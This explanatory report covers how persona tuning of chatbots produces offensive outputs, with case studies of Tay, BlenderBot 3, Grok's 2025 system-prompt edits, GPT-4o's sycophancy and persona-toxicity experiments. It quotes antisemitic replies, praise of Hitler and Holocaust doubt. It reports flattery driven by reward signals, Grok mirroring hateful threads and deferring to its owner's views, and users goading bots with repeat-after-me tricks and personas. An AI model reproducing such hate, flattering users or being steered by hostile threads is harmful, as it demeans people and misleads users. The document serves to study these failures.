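# Offensive chatbot outputs caused by persona tuning, and what they cost developers

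## How a chatbot gets its persona, and where a change can go wrong

A chatbot's persona is the consistent character, tone and attitudes it shows in its replies, such as those of a courteous assistant or a sarcastic friend. Developers choose the persona and keep adjusting it after release. Persona tuning is any deliberate change to the persona, whether the developer rewrites the chatbot's instructions, trains it further or alters its internal computation as it runs. After such a change, the chatbot sometimes insults people, swears or praises extremists, even though nobody asked it to. The best-known case is Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025.

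Nearly every current chatbot runs on a large language model, a mathematical function that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the reply is complete. Training sets the function's billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The persona comes from these weights and the text the model receives before it replies, not from explicit rules in the code, so a developer can change it in several places.

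### Training: from raw text to a character

In pretraining, the developer trains the model to predict the next word across an enormous body of human writing. To predict a forum quarrel well, the model needs some grasp of how each person in it talks, including the rude ones. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, therefore compare a pretrained model to an author who can voice a vast range of characters. On their account, later training selects and refines one of these characters, "the Assistant", and users mostly interact with it. The three, who work at the AI company Anthropic, are unsure how complete this account is. If it is roughly right, the model can still voice abusive characters after this training, and a change of persona can make them more likely to appear.

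A pretrained model does not yet work well as a chatbot. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, when only pretrained, named George W. Bush, then went on to state governors, gambling law and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, a model that had been through the later training stages, answered the same opening in two tidy sentences.

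Fine-tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format. The developer collects example exchanges with good replies and trains the model to predict those replies, so it learns their tone as well as their format. In an experiment that Lambert reproduces, researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model into several personalities and asked each where to buy steroids. Every version refused. The original wrote "I can't help with that", the caring version suggested healthier approaches, and the sarcastic version joked that the user was planning to become "the next Arnold Schwarzenegger". The sarcastic refusal is as safe as the others, but it mocks the user, and a developer who wants a livelier chatbot has to decide how much mockery to allow.

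Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes replies to a prompt, a reward signal scores them, and training makes higher-scoring replies more likely. The score often comes from a second model, trained on people's choices between pairs of replies. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce a given text word by word, whereas reinforcement learning scores the whole reply and doesn't specify how the model should improve it. The score only approximates what the developer wants, and training can raise it in ways the developer never considered.

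OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, and added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery.

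Developers mostly adjust personas in these later stages because pretraining takes so much computing. By Lambert's figures, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2.8 million processor-hours to pretrain its V3 model and 147,000, about 5% as many, for the reinforcement learning that turned it into R1. The later stages have taken a growing share of computing since then, but a developer can still repeat them without pretraining the model again.

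### Instructions, context and filters

The system prompt contains the developer's standing instructions, which the model reads before the user's message. It might set a name, a tone and a list of subjects to avoid. Changing it does not change the model's weights. A company that builds a product on someone else's model usually writes its own system prompt, so the same weights can serve a bank's help desk and a comedy app.

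The system prompt is one part of the context, which is everything the model reads before it replies. The context can also include the conversation so far, stored notes about the user, search results and posts in a thread. Users write much of this text, and strangers write some of it. BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta put on a public website in 2022, had a long-term memory and could search the internet. *BlenderBot 3* (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the chatbot's software added retrieved passages and recalled memories to the text from which the model wrote its reply. A hateful web page could therefore enter the context even if neither the developer nor the user had written any of it.

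Filters screen a model's replies before the user sees them. In BlenderBot 3, a separate classifier assessed each reply in the context of the conversation, a keyword list caught particular terms, and subjects such as self-harm triggered fixed messages. If a reply failed a check, the bot changed the subject. Such a filter hides an offensive reply but doesn't change how likely the model is to produce one.

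The table compares the layers. The times are rough orders of magnitude.

| Layer | Who can change it | Time to take effect | How to undo it | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The model's developer | Months | Replace the model | Users of every product built on the model |
| Fine-tuning | The developer, or anyone with the weights or paid access to a tuning service | Hours to weeks, plus release | Return to an earlier version | All users of that version |
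| Reinforcement learning | Mainly the developer | Days to weeks, plus release | Return to an earlier version | All users of that version |
| System prompt | The developer, or the company running the product | Minutes to hours | Restore the old text | All users of that product |
| Rest of the context | Users, and anyone whose posts or pages the model reads | The next reply | Start a new conversation, delete stored notes | Usually one conversation, or all readers of a public thread |
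| Filters | The company running the product | Minutes for a word list, longer for a classifier | Restore the old settings | All users of that product |

The GPT-4o episode shows that a developer can change a system prompt faster than it can replace a model. OpenAI finished releasing the update on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night, which eased much of the problem, and on Monday began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time and a single default personality for all of them. Because a system prompt is so easy to change, it is useful in an emergency, but it also lets a developer alter the persona for everyone in minutes, with far less checking than a new model gets.

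### What counts as offensive, and as unintended

In this report, an offensive output is a reply that demeans people, praises atrocities or uses abusive or obscene language where the developer did not want it. The definition depends on what the developer wants because the same sentence can be appropriate in some conversations but not others. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, separates fixed rules from defaults that users and client companies may override. The ban on abuse is partly a default. In a companion explanation, OpenAI says a user who asks for a "roast", a string of comic insults, should generally get one.

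Whether a reply is offensive also depends on who reads it and what came before it. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (2021) distinguishes a system that produces harmful content itself, the "Instigator (Tay) effect", from one that responds inappropriately to a user's harmful content, for instance by agreeing with it. If a chatbot answers a racist remark with "yes, exactly", a keyword filter will miss it because the reply contains no offensive words, so a useful filter has to check the conversation as well as the reply.

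"Unintended" needs the same care, since people use it for four rather different situations.

An offensive reply is a side effect of tuning when the developer meant to change the persona but not to cause the reply. For example, a developer might tune a chatbot to be more frank and find that it also becomes cruel. If the old version would have given an acceptable reply to the same message in the same context, there is good reason to suspect the tuning.

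The definition above does not cover a permissive mode that works as designed. If a company sells a foul-mouthed persona and the persona swears, the company intended the swearing, even if outsiders dislike it. Cases are harder to classify when the developer wanted vulgar jokes and the chatbot went on to use slurs.

Manipulation means that users deliberately extract a reply the developer did not want, through trick phrasing, role play or asking the bot to repeat their words. The more effort this takes, the more it excuses the reply. A reply that took an hour of ingenuity to extract is weaker evidence against a persona than one that followed a plain question.

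A software fault can make a chatbot produce offensive outputs when nobody is adjusting its persona. For example, a release tool might load an old system prompt, or a filter might fail to start. Developers can fix these faults with ordinary engineering, and retraining the model would be wasted effort.

Real incidents seldom fit only one of these types, and even a single type can have causes in several layers. During the GPT-4o incident, Willison (2025), in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts*, quoted an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, who blamed a system message with "unintended behavior effects". That message had told the model to adapt to the user's tone and preference. In a longer account a few days later, OpenAI mainly blamed reward signals and added that stored memories of users had sometimes made the problem worse. An instruction to adopt the user's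 tone also makes tuning harder to distinguish from manipulation, because a hostile user then pulls the persona towards hostility without any trick.

### Tay

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. It had the manner of a teenage girl and the slogan "The AI with zero chill". Fortune (2016) reported at the launch that Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and expected it to get smarter the more people talked to it. Within hours it was posting racist and sexist messages. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it answered "It was made up". Microsoft suspended the account within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

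In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability in Tay. The company said it had built filters, run user studies and stress-tested the bot, but it took full responsibility for missing this attack. It also pointed to XiaoIce, its chatbot in China, which about 40 million people were using.

The attack explains only part of Tay's behavior. Many of the worst tweets came from users who told Tay to repeat after them, and it is still not publicly known whether Microsoft built in that ability or Tay picked it up. But Tay's answer about the Holocaust was not produced this way. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* described a bot that began by parroting users and ended up generating charged posts of its own. Users were therefore manipulating a bot designed to learn from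 them. The filtering was also patchy. Tay gave safe stock answers about some contentious news subjects, such as the police killing of Eric Garner, but not about the Holocaust.

A week later, Tay had a failure that was close to a pure software fault. Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online during a test, and it posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police. It then got stuck in a loop, tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second to more than 200,000 followers.

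### BlenderBot 3

Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States on 5 August 2022. By the following Monday, Hearing (2022) had reported in *Meta asked users to test its A.I. chatbot* that the chatbot had called Jews "overrepresented among America's super rich" and claimed that Donald Trump was still president. Meyer (2022) added in *‘It is painful to see some of these offensive responses’* that it had claimed to be a plumber. Its persona was hardly stable, since it called Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, "a good businessman" in some conversations and "too creepy and manipulative" in others, Meyer reported. The remark about Jews contains no slur or swear word, so a keyword list would not have blocked it.

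Meta kept the demonstration running. In a note added to Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), research director Joelle Pineau called the replies "painful to see" but defended public testing as necessary. Pineau pointed out that users had to agree not to provoke the bot on purpose and had flagged only 0.11% of its replies as inappropriate.

That figure greatly understated the problem. *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) later analysed some 228,000 of the conversations. Users had flagged about 0.1% of replies as inappropriate, while paid raters who read a sample judged 1.1% to be so. At the raters' rate, about 30,000 of the 2.8 million replies in the data would be inappropriate. Many of the users' flags also appeared to be false alarms, since raters judged 46% of the replies flagged as inappropriate to be good.

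In the same data, provocation by users can explain only some of the inappropriate replies. About 30% of participants held what the researchers called adversarial conversations, in which the safety classifier flagged more than 5% of the messages. In these, 2.4% of the bot's replies were inappropriate, compared with 0.6% in ordinary conversations. Ordinary conversations were much more common, though, so they produced more than a third of all the inappropriate replies. The split is approximate, because the researchers call the 5% cut-off relatively arbitrary, but thousands of inappropriate replies came from conversations classed as ordinary.

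Shuster and colleagues state that BlenderBot 3 was not updated live and would be retrained in large batches. Its users therefore cannot have caused the first weekend's offensive replies by corrupting its weights, although press reports made it sound like another Tay by describing it as learning from its conversations. The replies came from its existing training, which included a large collection of Reddit discussions, or from the search results and chat in its context.

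Today's chatbots generally work this way too. Their weights stay fixed between releases, so a user who types abuse affects only the current conversation and perhaps some stored notes. Users can still influence training, but more slowly, when developers collect their conversations or clicks for the next version, as OpenAI did with its thumbs-up signal. The delay gives the developer a chance to clean the data. In a test that Shuster and colleagues report, training on data from helpful users alone gave a 4% error rate. The rate rose to 31% when half the users were trolls, and the best method for screening out bad users and bad examples lowered it only to 12%.

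Developers also set more of the persona in current systems than in earlier ones. BlenderBot 3 was fine-tuned on public dialogue datasets and had a filter on top, but it had no reinforcement learning stage. A current chatbot typically adds reinforcement learning and a detailed system prompt. These make its character much steadier, but they also create more places where one edit can change it for every user.

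### Why public replies carry more risk

BlenderBot 3 answered one person at a time on its own website. Its remarks reached the public because people such as the *Wall Street Journal* reporter Jeff Horwitz posted screenshots. Tay, by contrast, posted each reply publicly under a Microsoft account.

The number of messages a chatbot sends matters more when they are public. Even at the 0.6% rate of BlenderBot 3's ordinary conversations, Tay's 96,000 tweets would have included more than 500 inappropriate ones. In private chats, only one user would have seen most of those, but a single public tweet is enough for a headline, and readers share the worst ones.

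BlenderBot 3's users had confirmed that they were adults and accepted a warning about offensive statements, whereas a public bot can insult people who have never spoken to it. Anyone can join the thread and add to the context, and attackers can see which wording works and copy it within minutes. A public bot's behavior is also harder to correct, because restoring the old system prompt only stops new posts of the same kind. The old ones stay up until somebody deletes them, and if the bot reads its own thread before replying, they remain in its context.

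In private chats, however, a fault can go unnoticed for longer. BlenderBot 3's users did not report most of its inappropriate replies, and OpenAI needed a weekend of monitoring to be sure about GPT-4o, whereas Tay's faults became public on Twitter within hours.

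## Changing the system prompt: Grok in 2025

Grok answers in public, as Tay did. Anyone on X, xAI's social network, can tag @grok in a post, and the bot replies in the same thread. In 2025 xAI edited Grok's system prompt many times, and several edits led to replies that the company had to disown. xAI has published many of these prompts, so outsiders can compare the wording with what Grok then posted.

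### How a system prompt affects every reply

The chatbot's software puts the system prompt before the conversation, and the model predicts each word of its reply from all of that text. Training has made the model likely to follow instructions placed there. The system prompt therefore affects every word of every reply, but so do the user's message and the rest of the thread.

An instruction about tone applies to every conversation, including ones about the Holocaust, whereas a rule on how to report election results matters mainly when elections come up. The wording of a tone instruction also carries associations, because in the human writing from which a model learns, people who boast that they offend the politically correct tend to share other opinions and habits. If Marks and colleagues are right that a chatbot is a character voiced by the model, a prompt containing such a boast makes that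 whole type of character more likely, not just a blunter manner. This is a plausible account of Grok's behaviour, though nobody has measured it inside Grok.

In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025), Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, says that "a single sentence can fundamentally change the way these systems respond". Experiments support at least the claim that small edits affect answers on distant topics. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) uses pairs of short system prompts, one neutral and one with an added belief. In the harder version, the addition made the model a believer in a conspiracy theory, such as the claim that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and told it not to mention this. Kröger and Barkett then asked general political questions unrelated to the theory.

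The researchers turned the answers into numerical vectors and checked whether the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. With GPT-4o, the check caught all 62 altered prompts and wrongly flagged one of 38 unaltered ones. Results with Claude Sonnet 4 were nearly the same. The check also worked when the researchers added a conservative Christian outlook to Grok 4's real system prompt, which is much longer. But even typing errors in a prompt can trigger it, so a positive result shows that the answers changed but doesn't measure how far the opinions moved.

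According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, New York Times reporters ran Grok with the system prompts xAI had used on different dates and asked it 41 political questions from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to judge without "neutral statistics" under the prompt of 16 May 2025, but named the left under the prompt of 6 July. By 11 July the edits had moved its answers to the right on more than half the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a prompt can outweigh training on some subjects but not others.

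### When instructions conflict

A developer usually wants replies that are both engaging and responsible, and for most posts the model can provide both. It can't when a post praises Hitler, because only a reply that plays along will engage the poster. Training gives the model tendencies, such as putting the developer's instructions above a user's and declining some requests, but no fixed formula for resolving such conflicts. Which tendency prevails depends on the wording of the prompt and on the thread, so the same prompt can produce hundreds of harmless replies and then a vile one.

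The wording often favours engagement over responsibility. An instruction to be engaging applies to every post and suggests immediate actions, such as joking or matching the other person's tone. But an instruction to be responsible matters only once the model has recognised a post as hateful, and extremists often use coded language to prevent this.

Who gives the instruction also matters. The developer's prompt normally discourages edgy jokes that a user asks for, but if that prompt itself asks for irreverence, only the model's training can keep the reply from being offensive.

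### July 2025: from the announcement to the shutdown

Elon Musk had complained about Grok's politics for weeks. In June, Grok answered that right-wing political violence had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016, which NPR (2025) describes as true. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media". On 21 June he asked X users for statements that were "politically incorrect, but nonetheless factually true", to use as training material. Czopek found that many of the replies were false, including one that said Michelle Obama is a man.

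On Friday 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok "significantly" and that users would notice a difference. Over that weekend, xAI added two lines to the published system prompt, instructing Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid well-supported "politically incorrect" claims.

The early complaints were about political slant. In *Users accuse Elon Musk’s Grok of a rightward tilt*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that Grok had told a user that electing more Democrats "would be detrimental" and had cited the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new system prompt and called it more aggressive than before. Quiroz-Gutierrez noted that a prompt from two months earlier already contained a warning against deferring automatically to mainstream authority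 or media.

A second change, which outsiders could not see, followed at about 11 PM Pacific time on Monday 7 July. xAI later described it in a statement, which the Dutch web page *Groks instructies* reproduces. The company had updated software "upstream" of the bot, meaning software that runs before the model and helps prepare what it reads. The update unexpectedly appended a set of old instructions that xAI had already retired.

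Several of the eleven instructions covered routine matters, such as replying in the language of the post, leaving out links and not promising users anything. Others described a personality. Grok was to be "maximally based", internet slang for being bluntly unconcerned about what others think, and "extremely skeptical", with no blind deference to mainstream authority or media. It was also to mention any news or backstory related to a post and to avoid obvious reactions. None of the instructions dealt with hateful posts.

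By the morning of 8 July, xAI had noticed bad replies. The most widely read thread began with an account named Cindy Steinberg, apparently run by a troll, that had called children killed in a flood at a Christian summer camp in Texas "future fascists". Grok commented on the surname with the phrase "every damn time", an antisemitic meme about Jewish names. When users asked what the phrase meant, Grok explained it with a string of stereotypes about Jews. Grok had also claimed to recognise the account's owner in a screenshot from a video. NPR traced what looked like the same video to a 2021 TikTok post and found no sign that the woman in it was connected to the account.

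Far-right users noticed quickly. Andrew Torba, founder of the social network Gab, wrote that "incredible things are happening". Somebody asked under his post which 20th-century figure would be best suited to deal with "this problem". Grok answered "Adolf Hitler, no question" and used the meme again. When asked why Hitler would be effective, it described rounding people up, stripping them of rights and putting them in camps. Elsewhere it called itself "MechaHitler", after a character in the video game Wolfenstein, and neo-Nazi accounts goaded it into recommending a second Holocaust. Other users got it to write violent rape scenes. When people objected, it replied with lines like "truth ain't always comfy".

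xAI switched off Grok's replies on X at about 3:13 PM Pacific time, a little over 16 hours after the faulty update. The private version of the chatbot kept running. On the same day xAI deleted the line on politically incorrect claims from the published prompt, and the Grok account announced that the company was removing the posts and had acted to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X", which suggests a filter on outgoing replies.

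On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please. That fits the posts that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into writing, but Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reported that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

On the night of 11 to 12 July, xAI apologised for "horrific behavior", gave the 16-hour figure and stated that the fault was independent of the underlying language model. It had deleted the appended instructions, reworked the surrounding software and tested the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had gone wrong. Gold reports in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that the company turned the bot back on as it published this explanation.

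xAI did not give up on political incorrectness. The revised prompt, which The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior* quotes, kept the permission but asked for "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". Another edit was smaller and probably more useful. The July prompt had told Grok to assume bias in subjective viewpoints from the media, and the revised line added X users. Until then, xAI had warned Grok about newspapers and not about the posts it was replying to. The new prompt also let Grok ignore a user who tried to force a partisan answer or a fixed format on a political question.

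### The three lines that xAI blamed

xAI removed and tested instructions in turn to find out which of them had done the damage, and it settled on three. Critics have offered other explanations, but this is the most specific one that xAI has given. It described the effects of the three lines mostly as a group and tied only one effect to a single line.

The first line on xAI's list told Grok that "you tell it like it is" and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". xAI reported only the combined effect of the listed lines, which was that Grok set aside its core values "in certain circumstances" and gave unethical or controversial opinions in order to engage the user. The retired line permits offence without any condition, whereas the line in the published prompt permits politically incorrect claims if there is evidence for them. "Politically correct" is also vague,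 since people use it for both bureaucratic euphemism and ordinary decency towards Jews. Willison noted in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025) that the retired wording did not appear anywhere in xAI's published prompt history, so anyone relying on that history to find out what Grok had been told would have missed it.

Another of the three lines began "Reply to the post just like a human, keep it engaging" and forbade repeating information from the original post. This line best fits the effect on engagement that xAI described. The seemingly harmless ban on repetition may have made Grok's replies worse in hateful threads, because a reply that must share a post's mood without restating it has to add something new in the same spirit.

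xAI did name a separate effect for the remaining line, which read "Understand the tone, context and language of the post. Reflect that in your response." According to xAI, this line made Grok prioritise "adhering to prior posts in the thread", even unsavoury ones, over responding responsibly or refusing. This reinforced any leanings users had already introduced, including hate speech.

In the Steinberg case, Grok's context included the posts above its reply. If these were hostile and full of insinuations about a surname, a reply that matched their tone would be too. In a thread about gardening, the same instruction would have produced a friendly reply. Grok's public reply then became part of the thread, so when the next user asked a leading question, the context already included Grok's own use of the meme. Continuing in the same voice followed the instruction and was also the most likely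 continuation for a system that predicts text. Grok used the phrase "every damn time" again in its answer about Hitler. Nobody had to trick Grok into this, and its weights did not change.

Grok also mirrored its users outside those 16 hours. For *@GrokSet*, Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues (2026) collected about 1.1 million posts from 182,707 public threads with Grok between March and early October 2025. They ran Grok's replies through Detoxify, a program that scores text for insults, obscenity, threats and similar categories. It flagged 366 replies, or 0.09%. Three annotators read them all and found that Grok was rarely toxic unprompted. Usually, either a user had asked Grok to play a character, or a user had sworn and Grok had sworn back. One request was to translate a sympathetic message about floods in Nepal in the voice of the rapper Snoop Dogg, with curse words. In another thread,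 a user asked why a dead animal's feet moved in boiling water, then abused Grok with a slur. Grok gave a correct explanation, about heat and muscle proteins, in equally foul language.

The rate of 0.09% is a minimum, as Migliarini and colleagues stress, because X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them. Their figures support this. Although the collection period includes 8 July, Detoxify found no identity attacks and no severe toxicity. Deletion is one likely reason. The classifier may also have missed some offensive replies, since a sentence about Hitler spotting "the pattern" contains no slur. Obscene language was the largest category among the replies it flagged, with 150 of the 366.

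### February and May 2025

Twice earlier in the year, xAI had blamed an employee for changing Grok's prompt without approval. In the first case, which did not involve abuse, users found the instruction "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" in the system prompt in February 2025, a few days after the release of Grok 3. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee who had come from OpenAI had added the line without asking anyone, and that Musk had not been involved (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). According to eWeek, Babuschkin also said that the employee had seen negative posts on X and "thought it would help", and that the colleagues who reviewed the code had missed the change.

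xAI deleted the line as soon as users pointed it out. Since the line concerned one subject, its effect was narrow, and Grok's manners on other topics did not suffer. But the deletion did not bring the old answers back. In tests in April, Grok still no longer named Musk and Trump as leading spreaders of misinformation, although by xAI's account the prompt had not changed again. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) suspected that xAI was also steering the answers in some other way, for example by fine-tuning.

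The second change had a much wider effect. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reported xAI's statement that somebody modified the prompt of the reply bot on X at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May. Grok then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa, a false claim that Musk had repeatedly promoted, in replies on unrelated topics. One user asked about a photograph of a dog and got a long answer about the killing of white farmers. Another asked whether a baseball pitcher's reported pay was right, and Grok's answer did not mention baseball. When users complained, Grok apologised and then returned to "white genocide".

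xAI described the edit as an order to give a specific response on a political topic, but it did not publish the text. Grok told users that its prompt asked it to accept the narrative as real and to reflect this "even if the query is unrelated". *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* rightly warns that a chatbot is not a reliable witness to its own instructions. The wording would explain the dog and the baseball player, though. An instruction about one subject normally stays quiet until the subject comes up, and a clause extending it to unrelated questions would give it the reach of an instruction about tone.

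On 15 May, Grok also said it was "skeptical" that six million Jews were murdered in the Holocaust, because numbers "can be manipulated for political narratives". This may have been a side effect of the same edit. Grok had reportedly been instructed to doubt mainstream narratives in general, and The Decoder suggests that it applied this instruction to the Holocaust without anyone having intended it. xAI did not confirm the connection. If so, the edit's worst damage came from this general instruction rather than from the specific demand.

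xAI restored the earlier prompt. It admitted that somebody had "circumvented" its review process for prompt changes, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), promised stricter checks and began to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub. By 21 May, Grok was answering questions on both topics from mainstream academic sources. General scepticism stayed part of its instructions all the same, since the earlier prompt that Quiroz-Gutierrez described, with its warning about mainstream authority, dates from about the same time.

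### Grok 4 searches for itself

xAI released its next model, Grok 4, on 9 July, the day after the shutdown. Users soon found that if they asked "What is your surname?", it could answer with "MechaHitler". No line in its prompt called for this. Grok 4 had no surname, so it searched the internet, where the most prominent result was the viral meme about Grok's own posts from the day before the release. It took the meme for information and repeated it. The old instructions were gone by then, and their consequences came back through the search results.

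Grok 4 also searched for opinions to adopt. In *Grok* (2025), Willison describes asking it for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. In its visible reasoning, Grok said it had no personal opinions, then searched X for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". When another user asked the same question, Grok searched for its own earlier statements and answered "Palestine". MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reported that the data scientist Jeremy Howard counted 64 citations in one answer about the conflict, 54 of them about Musk's views.

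The system prompt did not mention Musk. It told Grok to find sources representing all sides, and it still contained the line on politically incorrect claims, which surprised Willison because xAI had removed that line from Grok 3 only days before. He guessed that Grok "knows" that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so often looked up Musk's view when somebody asked for its own. Grok responded very differently when he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support. It produced a long comparison with arguments for both sides, although he had requested a one-word answer.

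xAI confirmed the guess on 15 July. The model had reasoned that an AI has no opinions and had then looked for what xAI or Musk might have said, in order to align itself with the company. xAI had already tried a first correction. By 13 July it had written into the prompt that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that it was preparing a fix to the model itself, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). Then it added that replies "must stem from your independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of earlier versions of Grok, Musk or xAI.

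For the surname problem, xAI added a different instruction, which Willison (2025) copied from GitHub. The instruction was that, on questions about Grok's identity, behaviour or preferences, "third-party sources on the web and X cannot be trusted", and Grok should avoid searching. xAI later added "even when asked", presumably because users had told Grok to search anyway. Such prompt edits are quick to make, but each blocks only one route to a bad output, and the model's tendency to look for its identity in outside sources remains in the weights.

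### Experiments with assigned personas

Grok's instructions described a character without naming one. Since 2023, researchers have studied more explicit system prompts, which tell the model whom to imitate. They can then compare how toxic the same model's replies are, meaning how rude or disrespectful, with and without the persona.

*Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, 2023) reports the first large test, on the model behind ChatGPT in March 2023. The researchers told the model to speak exactly like one of 90 personas, including dictators, journalists, athletes and plain descriptions such as "a bad person". They then asked it to say something, usually something bad, about more than a hundred subjects, including countries, religions and professions. They sampled five replies for each combination, scored each reply from 0 to 1 for toxicity with an automated service called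 Perspective, and kept the highest score. They also measured how often the model answered when they asked for something toxic.

| Persona in the system prompt | Average toxicity | Share of toxic requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| A terrible person | 0.64 | 94% |
| Businesspeople | 0.15 | 52% |
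| Politicians in democracies | 0.18 | 59% |
| Athletes | 0.24 | 55% |
| Journalists | 0.29 | 70% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |

The worst personas, such as "a terrible person", made the model about six times as toxic as it was without one. The middle rows are more relevant to developers, because a company might well choose an athlete or a journalist as its chatbot's persona. Even "a normal person" answered toxic requests almost three times as often as the model without a persona, perhaps because a normal person, unlike an AI assistant, has no habit of declining. The scores exaggerate the toxicity an ordinary user would have seen, since the researchers asked for negative remarks and kept the worst of five responses.

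Newer models show the same pattern, with large differences between them. In *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2025) translated most of these personas into Chinese and tested them on Qwen-Turbo, Ernie 4.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3 and Hunyuan-Standard. They asked each model for remarks about 240 social groups, using six wordings that ranged from "say something good" to "say something toxic", and collected more than 1.4 million replies. They then calculated the ratio of each model's toxicity with a persona to its toxicity without one, for the same group and wording.

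With a "hateful" persona and a request for something toxic, Qwen's typical ratio was about 9.4. DeepSeek passed 10 with a "nasty" persona, even under milder wordings. Hunyuan mostly stayed between 1 and 1.3. Ernie reached the highest ratio, above 40, with a "dreadful" persona and a request to say something good. Ernie's toxicity without a persona was close to zero, so even a small increase would produce a large ratio. Still, the result shows that the persona could turn a request for praise into an insult.

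Hunyuan was steady, but it refused almost half of all requests on the first attempt, compared with about 30% for Qwen, 20% for Ernie and 7% for DeepSeek. All four refusal rates fell as Liu and colleagues repeated the same prompt up to ten times, which they interpreted as a weakening of the safeguard. But each attempt was a new request with no memory of the others, so repetition could not have weakened it. The fall more likely reflects how they counted refusals, since elsewhere in the study a prompt counts as refused only if the model refuses it every time. Either way, a model that refuses a prompt once may answer it the next time, which matters for a bot that receives the same provocation from thousands of users.

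A new persona can change a model's preferences as well as its manner. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) compared how a model ranked 500 tasks under 16 personas. Only the "evil" persona reversed the usual order, so that tasks the model otherwise preferred tended to rank low. This is somewhat reassuring for developers who only want a livelier chatbot, but it doesn't guarantee polite replies. In the 2023 tests, the persona of the boxer Muhammad Ali roughly tripled ChatGPT's toxicity without any instruction to be evil.

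## Rewarding a style, and how it spreads to other replies

A line in a system prompt stops affecting new conversations as soon as the developer deletes it. Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, so the effect of a reward signal remains after the developer switches the signal off. The effect can also appear in kinds of replies that the signal never scored. OpenAI has published unusually detailed measurements of one such case, in which ChatGPT began regularly mentioning goblins.

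### How a score becomes a habit

Suppose a developer wants a more playful chatbot. During reinforcement learning, automatic graders score each reply for several qualities, and the developer combines the scores in a weighted sum:

total reward = a × helpfulness + b × courtesy + c × playfulness

The multipliers a, b and c set how much each quality counts. OpenAI similarly says that the reward signals it chooses and their relative weights shape the behaviour its training produces.

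Suppose a = b = 1 and c = 0.5, and two replies explain black holes equally well and equally politely. One compares the black hole to a goblin hoarding gold and scores 0.9 for playfulness. The other has no joke and scores 0.5. The goblin reply's total is higher by 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, so training makes that whole reply more likely, including the word "goblin". The total doesn't show which words raised it. Over thousands of prompts, the effect on most words evens out because they occur about as often in high-scoring replies as in low-scoring ones. But if "goblin" appears mainly in the playful replies, it becomes a proxy, a feature that training strengthens because it accompanies the style.

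A proxy can spread faster than the style itself because it is easier to produce. A good joke about black holes is no use in an answer about tax returns, but a model can mention a goblin in either. Small advantages also add up over training. If each round raised the odds of mentioning a goblin by 5%, the share of replies that mention one would grow from one in a thousand to about one in nine after a hundred rounds. Developers usually slow this growth by adding a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

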